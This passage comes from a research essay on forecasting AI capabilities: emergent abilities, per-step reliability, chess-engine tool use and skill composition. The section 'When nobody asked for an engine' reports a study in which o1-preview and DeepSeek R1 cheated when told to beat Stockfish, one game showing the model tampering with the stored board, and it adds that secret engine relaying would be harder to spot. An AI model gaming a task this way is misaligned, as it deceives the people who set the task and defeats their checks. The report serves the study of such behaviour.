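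Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on arithmetic with OpenAI's GPT-3 family. When they counted only exactly correct answers, accuracy on long sums jumped as the models got larger. When they instead counted the wrong digits in the same answers, performance improved smoothly. With many more test questions, they found that even the smallest models sometimes got the full answer right, and did so more often than chance.

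"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" examined BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks on which other researchers had reported emergent abilities. More than 92% of the reported cases were scored either by exact match with the right answer or by a multiple-choice mark, and neither gives credit for a near miss. For Google's LaMDA models, the jumps in performance disappeared under a score based on the probability the model gave each option. The paper also produced "emergent" abilities in image models, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a harsh enough score.

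A task that uses tools may need many calls, and each call can go wrong in several places. Each step can therefore improve gradually while the system as a whole seems to go from useless to useful within one or two model generations.

### Why the jump can still matter

Users often need the whole task done. Wei, who had helped to define emergent abilities, replied to the kind of argument Schaeffer and colleagues make in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. He pointed out that for many tasks, people want exact answers. If the task is to add 15 and 23, the answer 37 is closer than most wrong answers, but it is no use to someone who needs 38.

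The same is true of attackers. Someone who needs ten steps to break into a company's network gains little from completing eight. If an AI system's success rate per step rises from 0.9 to 0.99, its chance of getting in rises from about 35% to 90%, so a gradual improvement in the system can suddenly put the company in much more danger. An attacker may also be able to try repeatedly. At 0.8 per step, a single attempt has only an 11% chance of success, but ten independent attempts have about a 68% chance of at least one success, so a defender who waits until single attempts usually work would act too late.

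*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares two software engineers who use the same coding agents. One checks the work every few hours and wants fewer mistakes in each stretch, so this engineer sees progress slow as accuracy nears 100%. The other wants the agents to work alone for as long as possible and keeps seeing large gains. Both are right about what matters to them. A forecaster therefore has to know which measure the user cares about, as well as how the model is improving.

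Gradual improvement per step doesn't guarantee a good forecast. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine that Schaeffer and colleagues had not explained how to predict which scores would jump, or when. Wei similarly said that predicting exact answers from a smoother score would be very useful, but that he had seen no substantial evidence that anyone could do it.

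The calculation for the ten-step task shows how such a forecast might work. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn it round to ask how long a task can be before a model's chance of finishing falls to one half:

$$H = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

A model that gets each step right 90% of the time has about a 50% chance of finishing a 7-step task without an error. At 99% accuracy per step, it has the same chance on a task of about 69 steps, and at 99.9%, about 693. These figures assume that the model's accuracy stays the same throughout the task. Sinha and colleagues tested this assumption by giving models a list of words, each with a number, and asking them to keep a running total as new words came in. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had its accuracy fall below 50% within 15 turns.

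This was partly because models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. Sinha and colleagues showed this by inserting wrong answers into the conversation history, which made later answers worse. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reason before answering largely avoided it. GPT-5 with reasoning carried out more than 2,100 steps.

Success on single problems can be an even poorer guide. In *h1* (2025), a model trained on single maths problems solved about 87% of them. If it had been as accurate at each step of a chain, it would have solved about 57% of four-problem chains, but it solved only 6.7%. Training on progressively longer chains helped, which suggests that keeping track of a long task is a separate skill that single-step tests don't measure. A forecaster could measure this skill too, but would first need to know that it matters.

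Some jumps also remain when researchers use smoother scores. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that scores on two sets of exam questions began to improve only once training loss had fallen below a certain level, even with partial credit. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), models trained to add numbers fell into two separate groups depending on the random seed, even under a continuous score. The seed is the arbitrary number that sets a training run's starting point. In such a case, a forecaster might be able to predict the odds of success but not which training run would succeed.

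A later review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that the choice of scoring method explains some reported jumps but not all of them. Another, *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), cites a finding that as few as 39% of tasks improve reliably with scale, and notes that better scoring methods reduce this irregularity but don't remove it. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that a jump in a score is weak evidence of a jump in ability, but this doesn't mean that abilities always improve smoothly.

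### What would count against this view

If combinations can be foreseen, a forecaster should be able to predict how well a language model and a tool will perform together from the model's success at each step, the tool's own score, and results for the same tool with smaller models. Forecasts of agent performance are the most direct test of this. Tools should also help most where the model has a known weakness, and similar language models should add little to one another's abilities.

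In Toolformer, tools made little difference to models below about 775 million parameters. If the scoring produced this threshold, the smaller models should already have been improving with size at parts of the task, such as choosing the right tool or copying the right numbers into the calculator. If those skills also stayed flat and then jumped at the same size, the scoring would not explain the threshold.

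To test whether combinations can be foreseen, forecasters have to choose their measures and publish their predictions before anyone runs the combined system. Afterwards, somebody can nearly always find a score that rose smoothly, so no result would count against the view that combinations are predictable. Large, repeated errors in forecasts made beforehand would be strong evidence against that view, especially if they continued after forecasters had tested the same tool with several smaller models.

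A forecaster who knows how strong the weakest skill is can allow for a weakest-link effect. Skills that are all strong separately but still fail together would be much harder to explain. The chains of maths problems in *h1* are already an example, although a forecaster who had also seen the model score 37% on chains of two and 21% on chains of three would have expected it to do badly on chains of four.

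## What a chess engine adds to a language model

Such a forecast is easier for chess because testers have already rated language models and chess engines separately, and because a model that uses an engine does little more than request moves and pass them on.

### How strong the two parts are

The Elo system rates players, human or machine, from their results against one another. Counting a win as 1 and a draw as one half, a player with rating $R$ can expect this score per game against an opponent with rating $R_o$:

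$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_o - R)/400}}$$

Two players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. A lead of 200 rating points raises the stronger player's expected score to 0.76, and a lead of 400 raises it to 0.91.

*LLM Chess* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 50 language models, first against an opponent that picked legal moves at random. Most could not reliably beat it. A few of the best then played Dragon, an engine with adjustable strength. OpenAI's o3, running at low effort, reached a rating of 758, slightly above the average player on Chess.com.

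Newer models are much stronger. In November 2026, the top language model on ChessBenchLLM, a public rating list, was Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, rated 2243. OpenAI's highest-rated model was GPT-6 Astra at 1996, and Anthropic's was Claude Fable 5.2 at 1867. Some of these ratings are based on very few games. Gemini 4 Carbon had played only 13 at the setting used for its rating, so its true strength could plausibly be anywhere from 2038 to 2449.

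A model's rating also depends heavily on the test. Chessdom reports a third rating for o3, from a 2025 contest on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions:

| Test | Conditions | o3's rating |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Chess | Low effort; the model can request the board and a list of legal moves | 758 |
| ChessBenchLLM | One retry after an illegal move, then forfeit | 1334 |
| Kaggle Game Arena | Text only, with no tools and no check on moves | 1686 |

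The notes to LLM Chess' *Leaderboard* state that Elo ratings from different pools of players are not comparable, and the table shows why.

CCRL (2026), a group that tests chess programs, rated the engine Stockfish 17.1 at 3792 in fast games. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) lists its successor, Stockfish 18, at 4093 and 3829, though in two variants of chess that shuffle the starting position.

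Taken at face value, the ratings put Stockfish 17.1 about 1,550 points ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon. With that gap, the language model would score about one point in 7,500 games on average. If the engine scale overstated Stockfish's rating by 500 points, the model would still average only about one point in 420 games. The ratings are too rough to rank language models of similar strength, but the engine's lead is far larger than any likely error.

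### Passing on the moves

A model that consults the engine before every move and passes on each answer correctly plays exactly as well as the engine. The forecaster therefore has to estimate only how often the hand-off fails, whether through a missed call, a bad input or a misread result. The earlier calculation for a ten-step task applies here too, so a model that relays each move correctly with probability *p* has a *p*<sup>40</sup> chance of a flawless 40-move game:

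| Moves relayed correctly | Flawless game | Flawless game with one retry per error |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.5% | 67% |
| 99% | 67% | 99.6% |
| 99.9% | 96% | Over 99.9% |

The last column assumes that something catches each error. Chess software rejects an illegal move, but it accepts a legal move that the engine never recommended. A retry also helps less if the model has lost track of the board and makes the same mistake again.

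How much an error matters depends on the rules and the opponent. Suppose the model relays 99% of moves correctly and forfeits the game after any error. The pair then scores about 67% against any opponent the engine would beat. Its measured rating would be about 1620 if all its opponents were rated 1500, and about 2620 if they were all rated 2500. Without forfeits, the engine would usually recover from one bad move against an amateur, but it might not against another engine. Forecasting the pair's rating therefore requires knowing these conditions as well as *p*, but all of them are easy to find out.

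Models vary widely in how reliably they supply valid moves. In Kolasani and colleagues' games against the random opponent, every model could request a list of legal moves at any time, but those without special training in reasoning still lost 72% of their games by failing to supply a valid move or command. Reasoning models lost 24% that way, and o3 lost none.

Cui, Ling and Ng (2026), in *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, came closer to testing the relay itself. For 100 chess puzzles, they gave two language models a structured list of Stockfish's best moves, including what to play after each of the opponent's three strongest replies. They scored the final position by the player's chance of winning. Stockfish itself scored 0.877. The list raised o3's score from 0.622 to 0.851 and that of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, from 0.195 to 0.602.

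The opponent in the test chose from the same three replies, so a model that looked up the right move each time should have scored close to 0.877. Measured against that score, o3 achieved 90% of the possible gain and gpt-oss-120b achieved 60%. The engine's strength limits the possible gain, but each model has to be tested to find out how much of it the model will achieve.

The result also depends on what the engine is used for. Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, used an engine only to check moves. RedPajama 3B, a small general-purpose language model, suggested moves in checkmate puzzles, and the software told it when a move was illegal or not good enough. With one attempt and no feedback, the model found a correct move in 1.2% of positions. Ten attempts without feedback raised this to 2.0%, and up to ten with feedback raised it to 21.2%. The share of positions in which the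 model produced a legal move rose even more, from 19.3% with a single attempt to 95.3% with feedback.

Stockfish could solve almost all of these positions itself. The same two components could therefore have scored 21% if the engine checked the moves or nearly 100% if it supplied them.

Feedback did not help every model. ChessGPT, a model trained on chess material, found a correct move in 58.7% of positions with ten attempts and no feedback, but in only 33.8% with feedback. Tang suggests that checking helps less when a model already has some of the engine's knowledge. That is plausible, but the separate scores of ChessGPT and the engine did not indicate that feedback would do worse than letting the model try again.

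### Putting an engine's strategy into words

A language model adds nothing to a chess engine's strength when the only goal is to win, but it can add something when the goal is to explain moves. An engine produces moves and numerical evaluations that even strong players can find hard to interpret, while a language model writes fluent explanations, though the moves it explains are often bad.

Cui and colleagues tested whether a language model and a chess engine together could produce explanations that help someone play. In their main experiment, o3 turned Stockfish's list of moves for each chess puzzle into a written description. A language model then played the puzzle with only the board and this description. For comparison, o3 also wrote descriptions without the engine's moves, using only a few keywords about each puzzle's themes, such as "fork".

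| What the player received | Score of o3 as player | Score of gpt-oss-120b as player |
|---|---|---|
| Board only | 0.622 | 0.195 |
| Description written from keywords | 0.648 | 0.475 |
| Description written from the engine's moves | 0.813 | 0.580 |
| The same description after o3 had criticised and revised it | 0.851 | 0.654 |
| The engine's list of moves | 0.851 | 0.602 |

When o3 played, nearly all the benefit came from the engine, since descriptions without its moves barely helped. The weaker player gained from both the engine and the descriptions. It did slightly better with the revised description than with the list itself, though the difference is small compared with the variation between runs.

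Cui and colleagues then tested 30 university students on puzzles from a children's chess book that included written solutions. When the opponent could choose the most awkward of three replies, the students averaged 0.437 without help, 0.513 with o3's descriptions and 0.531 with the book's. Perfect play scored 0.722. When the opponent always made the expected reply, the students averaged 0.604 with o3's descriptions and 0.573 with the book's. o3's descriptions seem to have conveyed the main plan well and the alternatives less well, but both differences between o3 and the book are small compared with the variation between students.

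Testing the descriptions only on language models would have led a developer to expect them to help people much more than they did. On the harder version of the test, o3's descriptions closed about 70% of the gap between unaided and perfect play when o3 was the player, but only about 27% when students were. The study measured how well students played with a description in front of them, not whether they learned to play better without one.

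### An engine's network inside a language model

*Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) describes Queen, a system that connects a neural network from the open-source chess engine Leela Chess Zero to SmolLM3, a language model with 3 billion parameters. Extra layers between them, rather than a tool call, give the language model access to Leela's internal representation of the board.

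The team first trained these layers on questions about the board, such as which piece stands on a square or which moves would give check. It then used the same kinds of questions about positions several moves ahead. Training on explanations written by GPT-5.6 Sol then brought Queen's rating to 1782.

Queen then went through seven more rounds of training. In each, it wrote explanations of the positions that its most promising moves would lead to, and another language model merged these into an explanation of the original position. The team discarded merged explanations that led to worse moves and trained Queen on the rest. Queen's rating rose to 2697. In the same test, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 2201 and GPT-5.6 Sol 2071, both without an engine. On ChessBenchLLM, GPT-5.6 Sol is rated only 1587 at the same effort setting.

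Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo Once Its Chess Engine* (2026) points out that Leela's network alone has a rating of 2987 in the same paper. That is 290 points above Queen, so the network would be expected to score about 84% against it. Queen is therefore weaker than its strongest component. Bhaskar and colleagues attribute the lost strength to the difficulty of expressing the network's knowledge in language. Each of their ratings comes from only 32 games, all against engines.

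They also tested Queen without some of its parts. A version without Leela's strong chess network lost all 32 games and received a rating of 514, the lowest the test could give. A version that kept the network but skipped the training questions did just as badly in games and even worse on puzzles. Its first move avoided a serious mistake in only 1.3% of the puzzles, compared with 9.7% for the version without Leela's network.

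Novaknown reports a loss of 2,183 points from removing the engine, but this compares the finished Queen with a version that never went through the seven rounds. Between versions at the same stage of training, the loss was at least 1,268 points.

A forecaster who knew only the separate ratings of Leela and SmolLM3 could have predicted only that Queen would end up between hopeless and 2987. Queen's early results were a better guide. It gained between 159 and 242 points in each of the first four rounds, lost 105 in the fifth, and gained 125 and 138 in the last two. A forecaster who had seen the first few rounds could have expected a strong player, but not the setback in round five.

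Queen's explanations were less impressive than its play. GPT-5.6 Sol graded Queen's explanations and its own from 1 to 5. It gave both 3.51 for covering the right alternatives, but for using chess ideas correctly it gave Queen 2.76 and itself 3.61. Bhaskar and colleagues suspect that ideas Queen invented in one round became training material for the next. Novaknown notes that the judge was also a competitor and that no human players took part. Giving Queen's explanations to students, as Cui and colleagues did with o3's, would better test whether they are useful.

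### Whether a borrowed skill counts

People can agree that a language model won at chess by calling the chess engine Stockfish and still disagree about whether the model is good at chess. In May 2025, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who write the newsletter AI Snake Oil, imagined a more competent version of o3 that could find anything online and run any program it found. If asked to play chess, it would download an engine and play at a superhuman level, even though language models were mediocre players on their own. They thought such a system would arguably meet some definitions of AGI.

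Kapoor and Narayanan think this mostly shows how little such definitions matter. They sort the definitions into three kinds, based on a system's effects on the world, its internal workings or its behaviour in tests. A borrowed skill counts fully in a test of behaviour, but they still expect their imagined system to fail badly at many real tasks. They also separate a system's capability, its capacity to solve a given task correctly, from its power to change the environment, which depends on what people allow it to do.

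Chess with a downloaded engine does not fit neatly on either side of that line. The system solves the task only because someone has given it internet access and permission to run programs. Without those, its rating would fall by well over a thousand points, although the model itself would be unchanged.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) focuses more on the abilities of the model itself. It defines AGI as an AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and it scores models on ten mental abilities taken from a theory of human intelligence. GPT-5 scored 57% overall but 0% for storing new long-term memories. The paper uses the term "capability contortions" for cases in which a strength covers up a weakness. One example is a model that searches the web because it cannot reliably recall facts. The search improves the answers but hides the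 poor recall and the lack of any lasting memory of past experience.

The same argument applies to an engine that makes up for a model's poor planning. If a tournament changed how the knight moves, a standard engine would no longer give sound advice, and the model would have to rely on its own weak play. The model's earlier score with Stockfish would have been a bad guide to how well it copes with unfamiliar problems, which is a large part of what people mean by intelligence.

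But a model that is good at programming might write a new engine for the changed game. It would still rely on an engine to play, though the ability to build one would be its own. To measure intelligence, testers therefore need to know whether the model found a ready-made solution or created one. They can find out by changing the task so that the ready-made solution no longer works.

The source of the skill matters much less when the question is about effects on the world. Someone who wants a good move has no reason to care which component found it. Hendrycks and colleagues do not dispute this, since they state that their score does not directly predict automation or economic change. The effects depend more on how much people could already do without the language model. Stockfish is free, so anyone who wants to cheat in an online game can already use it, and a model that calls it adds mainly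 convenience. A language model would make a bigger difference if it operated a specialised system that few people know how to use.

### Bolted-on and integrated skills

One researcher, in an online discussion among people who study AI risk, proposed classifying superhuman skills by how integrated they are with the rest of the system, rather than by where they come from. At one extreme, the skill is like an attached narrow tool that developers could separate and give to people, who would use it almost as well as the system does. At the other extreme, the skill draws on everything else the system can do, and what the system has learned from it carries over to very different tasks. The researcher thought that in 2025 the skills leading models had practised most were closer to the first extreme, but that integration was increasing.

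A skill inside a model's own network can be almost as isolated as an engine the model reaches through tool calls. Tang's puzzle solver KinGPT, which has 25 million parameters and was trained only on chess positions and their best moves, found a correct move in 84.6% of the checkmate positions. ChessGPT, which is more than 100 times larger, scored 27.9% with a single attempt. But KinGPT can only solve puzzles. Another version of KinGPT, trained on far fewer positions from ordinary games, scored 2.2% on the same puzzles.

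Chess skill is similarly separate from general capability in general-purpose models. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a model from 2023, has a rating of 1643 on ChessBenchLLM. GPT-4, which is from the same year and much more capable in general, has a rating of 6.

Queen is harder to classify. Its chess skill looks like a separate add-on, because developers can detach Leela's network, which plays better alone. But in 1,000 positions with at least five almost equally good moves, Queen chose a different move from Leela 53.8% of the time. This is weak evidence of integration, because the choice hardly mattered in those positions. Improved planning in some other game would be stronger evidence.

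Even that would need a careful comparison. Another participant in the discussion observed that people who excel at one subject often learn the next one quickly because they are clever. To rule out general ability as the explanation, a developer could take two copies of the same model, train only one on chess, and compare how quickly they learn another game.

Whether a skill is bolted on or integrated matters more to a forecaster than whether it counts as the model's own. A bolted-on chess skill affects how well the system plays chess, which can be predicted from the engine's rating and how reliably the model relays moves. An integrated skill could also improve the system's work in areas that nobody thought to test.

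### When nobody asked for an engine

Kapoor and Narayanan treat downloading an engine as a sensible way to play chess, but in a tournament it would be cheating. A model told only to win has to work out from context which methods the user would accept.

In early 2025 Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, told seven language models to win against the chess engine Stockfish, which none of them could beat fairly. According to TIME, OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat in 37% of its games and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 in 11%, without any hint from the researchers. The other five did not try unless prompted. Only o1-preview succeeded, in 6% of its games, or about one attempt in six. In one game, it reasoned that the task was to win, not necessarily to win fairly, then altered the stored position in its favour. Secretly relaying moves from a second engine would be harder to spot than this,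 because every move would be legal.

Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, called the figures approximate because developers often change their models without announcing it. In early tests, o1-preview cheated more often, but the rate later dropped, and the team left the early ones out of the final results. R1's success rate may be too low because its service was unstable during the study and the researchers could not give it as much time to think.

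OpenAI's o1, a more powerful model released a few months after o1-preview, did not try to cheat. Palisade's researchers suspected that OpenAI had tightened its safeguards, but could not tell whether the company had blocked this trick or made the model more honest in general. A prediction of o1's behaviour based on o1-preview's results would have been wrong, and neither model's chess rating would have helped.

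## Whether skills inside one model combine as their separate scores suggest

A language model and a chess engine are separate programs, so a tester can rate each alone. Two skills inside one model share the same network, so the tester has to set some tasks that need only one skill and others that need both. If skills combine predictably, the single-skill scores should show roughly how the model will do on the combined tasks.

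Arora and Goyal's theory predicts that combined skills improve with scale much as single skills do, but later. They then helped design a test of how many skills a model can combine.

### Several skills in one short text

In *Skill-Mix*, Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) listed 101 language skills, such as metaphor and the red herring, and 100 topics, such as sewing and duelling. Each task named a topic and a few skills drawn at random. The model had to write a text on the topic that showed all of the skills and had fewer sentences than skills. GPT-4 graded the texts and gave full marks only to those that met all these requirements and made sense. Each model had three attempts at a task, and the best one counted.

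| Skills requested | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94% | 53% | 28% |
| 3 | 68% | 20% | 2% |
| 4 | 52% | 8% | 0% |
| 5 | 36% | 4% | Not tested |
| 6 | 29% | Not tested | Not tested |

The product rule would predict most of the steep fall in GPT-4's scores. When the task named six skills, GPT-4 showed 84% of them on average. With an independent 84% chance of showing each skill, it would show all six about 35% of the time, not far above the actual 29%. However, the 84% comes from texts that already combined six skills, so this doesn't show that tests of single skills would have predicted the result.

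GPT-4 had probably not memorised these combinations. Under stricter grading, and with the 17 most common skills excluded, it still earned full marks on 8% of the six-skill tasks. Yu and colleagues estimated that a large public collection of training text would contain at most about one in a thousand such combinations of skills and topic. GPT-4's training data is secret, but it would have to be very different from that collection for memorisation to explain the successes.

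The scores of the smaller models depend heavily on the grader. Llama-2-70B gave itself full marks on 47% of the three-skill tasks, while GPT-4 gave it full marks on 2%. Yu and colleagues checked samples by hand and found GPT-4 to be the more reliable grader.

Standard benchmarks predicted the results poorly. Qwen-14B-Chat beat Llama-2-70B on tests of knowledge, coding and mathematics, but earned full marks on only 16% of the two-skill tasks, compared with Llama's 28%. Yu and colleagues suspect that some developers had trained their models to do well on the benchmarks. But those benchmarks didn't test skills such as using metaphor or red herrings, so the comparison doesn't show whether separate scores on those skills would have predicted the results better.

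Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024), in *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, did measure the skills themselves. They trained Llama-2-13B on texts that GPT-4 had written to show one, two or three skills, then tested it on the same kind of task:

| Skills per training text | One skill | Two skills | Three skills | Four skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 52% | 17% | 2% | 0% |
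| One | 87% | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| One or two | 88% | 50% | 12% | 1% |
| One, two or three | 89% | 51% | 24% | 8% |

In the second and third rows, the two versions of the model were almost equally good at single skills, but one combined two skills more than three times as often as the other. A forecaster with only the single-skill scores would have expected the same result from both.

The model also got better at combining skills it had not been trained to combine. The training texts with two or three skills used only literary and rhetorical ones, yet the model's score for combining three skills from other areas, such as logic and common sense, rose from 4% to 37%. Zhao and colleagues therefore describe combining skills as a skill in its own right. How much a model needs separate training in it seems to vary between models. Training Mistral-7B on single skills alone raised its score for combining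 two skills from 18% to 43%.

### The weakest-link effect

CrossEval tests skills closer to everyday use. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Law of the Weakest Link*, wrote its 1,400 prompts, 100 for each of seven skills (English, Spanish, reasoning, coding, image recognition, tool use and long documents) and 100 for each of seven pairings of these skills. GPT-4o graded the answers of 17 models, using sample answers that human experts had already scored, and the team converted the grades to a scale from 1 to 100.

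In 58 cases, a model's scores for the two separate skills differed by more than 3 points. In 38 of these, the combined score was lower than both. Gemini 1.5 Flash, for example, scored 63 for reasoning and 57 for images, but 52 for tasks that needed both. In the other 20, the combined score was between the two but closer to the lower one. Llama 3.1 405B scored 69 for reasoning and 48 for tool use, and 52 for tasks that needed both.

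Averaging the two skills' scores would therefore have overestimated combined performance every time, and using the weaker score would still have overestimated it in most cases. The product rule doesn't apply because the scores are grades for quality, not success rates.

However, most of the combined tasks used new prompts, which may have been harder. The prompts for reasoning in Spanish were instead translated from the English reasoning prompts. The 17 models scored on average only 1.6 points lower on the translations than on the originals, and five scored higher. On the prompts about long documents and code, which were new, every model scored lower than it did on the weaker of the two skills alone, by about nine points on average. This contrast suggests that harder prompts account for part of the weakest-link effect, although Spanish may be unusually easy to combine with other skills.

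Zhong and colleagues also tried changing one skill at a time by giving two models extra instructions. Instructions about images raised Claude 3 Haiku's image score by 3.7 points and lowered its reasoning score by 1.4, while its combined score, for tasks that needed both skills, rose by 4.6. Instructions about reasoning, its stronger skill, raised its reasoning score by 2.9 points and lowered its image score by 1.0, while its combined score fell by 3.5. Across both models, one skill improved while the other declined in ten cases, and in nine of them the combined score moved in the same direction as the weaker skill's score. The team had tuned the instructions on CrossEval itself, though, so the gains might be smaller on new prompts.

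All 17 models date from 2024 or earlier. Tests of newer models use other tasks, so they can't show whether the combined score is still so close to the score for the weaker skill. They do suggest that combining skills remains a problem. In Bandi and colleagues' test of tool use, for example, combining results wrongly was still a common cause of failure for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

### Skills that work alone and fail together

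The clearest case of skills failing to combine comes from an artificial experiment. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) gave small models new skills without changing the models themselves. It used soft prompts, which are short blocks of learned numbers placed in the input where words would normally go. One block made the model shift a row of digits to the left, so that 26647378 became 66473782. Another made it swap neighbouring digits in pairs, so that 66473782 became 66747328. Others made it edit a name or a total in a record.

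The researchers then tested the blocks in pairs. In one condition, the model received both blocks in a single call and had to give the final answer directly. In the other, the model applied one skill and wrote out the result, then applied the other skill to that result in a second call.

| Task and model | Both skills in one call | One skill per call |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6.4% | 100% |
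| Digits, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.3% | 99.9% |
| Digits, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9% | 88.2% |
| Digits, Gemma-3-1B | 2.7% | 100% |
| Records, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 7.6% | 100% |
| Records, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.1% | 100% |
| Records, Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0% | 99.0% |

The 88.2% includes one skill that the 7B model never learned properly. Without that skill's training run, the figure is 98.1%. In the record tasks, every skill was at least 90% accurate on its own, so the product rule predicts at least 81% for a pair. The results are so far below this that something must go wrong when the two blocks are together.

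The researchers could not identify the cause. With two calls, neither block is present while the other is in use, the intermediate result is written down, and the model computes twice. The experiment doesn't separate these advantages, but it does show that the skills are fragile. Leaving 20 empty positions between a digit skill and its input almost eliminated the skill in 63 of 66 cases. After retraining with filler in those positions, the skills on the smallest model worked despite the filler, but a second trained skill still suppressed the first in 73 of 81 tests, so distance from the input does not fully explain the failure. Most of the wrong answers on digits matched neither skill's output, so the model was not simply skipping a step.

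Training the skills side by side solved the problem only for the exact blocks used in training. When the researchers trained a skill next to another block that they kept fixed, median accuracy on the pair reached 98.0% on the smallest Qwen model and 95.3% on the next. When they then replaced the fixed block with another that performed the same operation and scored at least 90% alone, accuracy fell to 12.7% and 0.5%.

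Soft prompts lack the agreed format for inputs and outputs that lets one calculator replace another. Two blocks can produce the same answers when used alone and still affect the rest of the network differently. The trained skill had apparently adapted to one particular block rather than to the operation that block performed, and no test of the replacement by itself could have predicted the failure.

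Retraining one skill of a failing pair on eight combined examples improved the pair, but the retrained skill's median accuracy on its own fell to between 1% and 23%, depending on the model and training run. That accuracy stayed at 89% or above when the retraining also included the skill's original task.

This is strong evidence that good separate scores don't guarantee a working combination, but weak evidence about how often large models fail this way. The models had at most 7 billion parameters and the tasks were artificial. The digit skills also combined almost perfectly with operations that the model already knew and that had appeared in the skills' training. When the researchers replaced the blocks with written instructions and worked examples, the 7B model did about as well in one call as in two on 16 of the 18 pairs that edited different fields of a record. People and agents usually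 give a model new skills in writing, so they may see much less of this interference.

### Examples in the prompt

Written examples can still mislead a model about how skills fit together. In *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave 12 open models examples of two simple operations and a few of both together. In one task, an asterisk before two words meant replacing each with its opposite, and a hash sign after them meant swapping their order, so "Rich Humble" with both symbols should become "Proud Poor".

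The models did better on the combined task when given more examples of it, as expected, but usually did worse when given more examples of the single operations. Llama-13B's average accuracy dropped by 7.5% when the number of examples for each operation rose from 2 to 30. The models tended to match the question to whichever examples were most common and perform only the operation those examples showed. They also relied more on the symbols than on what happened to the words.

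Adding worked steps to the combined examples did not reliably help, because the models often failed to connect a single-operation example with the right step. Liu and colleagues improved the results by rewriting each single-operation example as a combined one with a step marked as missing. A forecast based on the original prompts would therefore have underestimated what the models could do. Most of the models were from 2023 or 2024, and newer ones may recognise such combinations more easily.

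### Training on combinations

In reinforcement learning, a model tries many problems, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Developers use it widely to improve reasoning, so it matters whether this training also teaches models to combine what they know.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught Llama-3.1-8B a set of 25 functions that change a string of letters, for example by removing the vowels. The functions had meaningless names, so the model could not guess what they did. The team then trained copies of the model in different ways. Reinforcement learning on single functions brought accuracy on them to about 90%, but accuracy on two functions applied in a row stayed below 25%, where the product rule would predict 81%. Reinforcement learning on pairs raised accuracy on pairs to 64%. It also raised accuracy on three functions from 5%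 to about 30%, and on four from 1% to 15%, although the model had never been trained on more than two in a row.

Reinforcement learning on pairs also changed the kind of mistakes the models made. Without it, most mistakes came from ignoring one of the functions or misreading how they fitted together. After this training, the most common mistake was getting a single function wrong. Separate scores are then much more useful for forecasting, because the single skills have become the main limit on performance.

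The ability to combine skills also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player reaches a target using a given set of numbers. Accuracy on three-number puzzles rose from about 17% to 35% after the model had practised combining string functions. A model that had practised on strings but never learned Countdown's basic steps failed completely, so the improvement needed both the basic steps and practice at combining. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) similarly finds that a model learned to combine remembered facts with facts in a text only if it already had both skills.

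*OMEGA* (2025) reports a less encouraging result for mathematics. Reinforcement learning on separate skills often raised accuracy on them above 69%, but almost all the models then failed at problems that needed two of those skills together. Yuan and colleagues suggest that this happened because *OMEGA*'s training never rewarded the models for combining skills.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, found the same difference with operations such as inserting an item into a list. Training on single operations did little for sequences of them, while training on sequences improved both. They also derived a limit on how often a model that is good at single steps can fail at the whole task:

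$$P(\text{failure}) \le C \times \varepsilon$$

Here *ε* is the model's error rate on single-step tasks, and *C* measures how poorly those tasks cover the situations that arise during a longer task. Suppose the error rate is 1% and the longer task has ten steps. If the single-step tasks contain the same situations in the same proportions, *C* is 10 and the model fails at most 10% of the time. If one situation is five times as common in the longer task as in the single-step tasks, *C* is 50 and the limit rises to 50%. When a task branches, several next steps may be possible at once. This never happens in a single-step test, so even a perfect single-step score doesn't guarantee success on a branching task.

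A tester can therefore make single-skill scores more informative by testing each skill in the situations where a model would use it halfway through a real task. The tester can't judge how hard a combination will be from the number of skills alone. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found that models learned Countdown solutions with evenly divided steps before long, one-sided chains, and that some chains stayed unreliable.

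Researchers disagree about how much of the ability to combine skills comes from reinforcement learning itself. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning extended a model's skill from two-part problems to longer ones, but only if the model had already been trained on some two-part solutions. Without that training, reinforcement learning achieved nothing. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning alone stayed below 3% on chains of four string functions, but reached about 50% after a warm-up on combined examples. Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, find that a handful of well-chosen examples creates the ability, and that reinforcement learning then maintains it but does not extend it to longer combinations.

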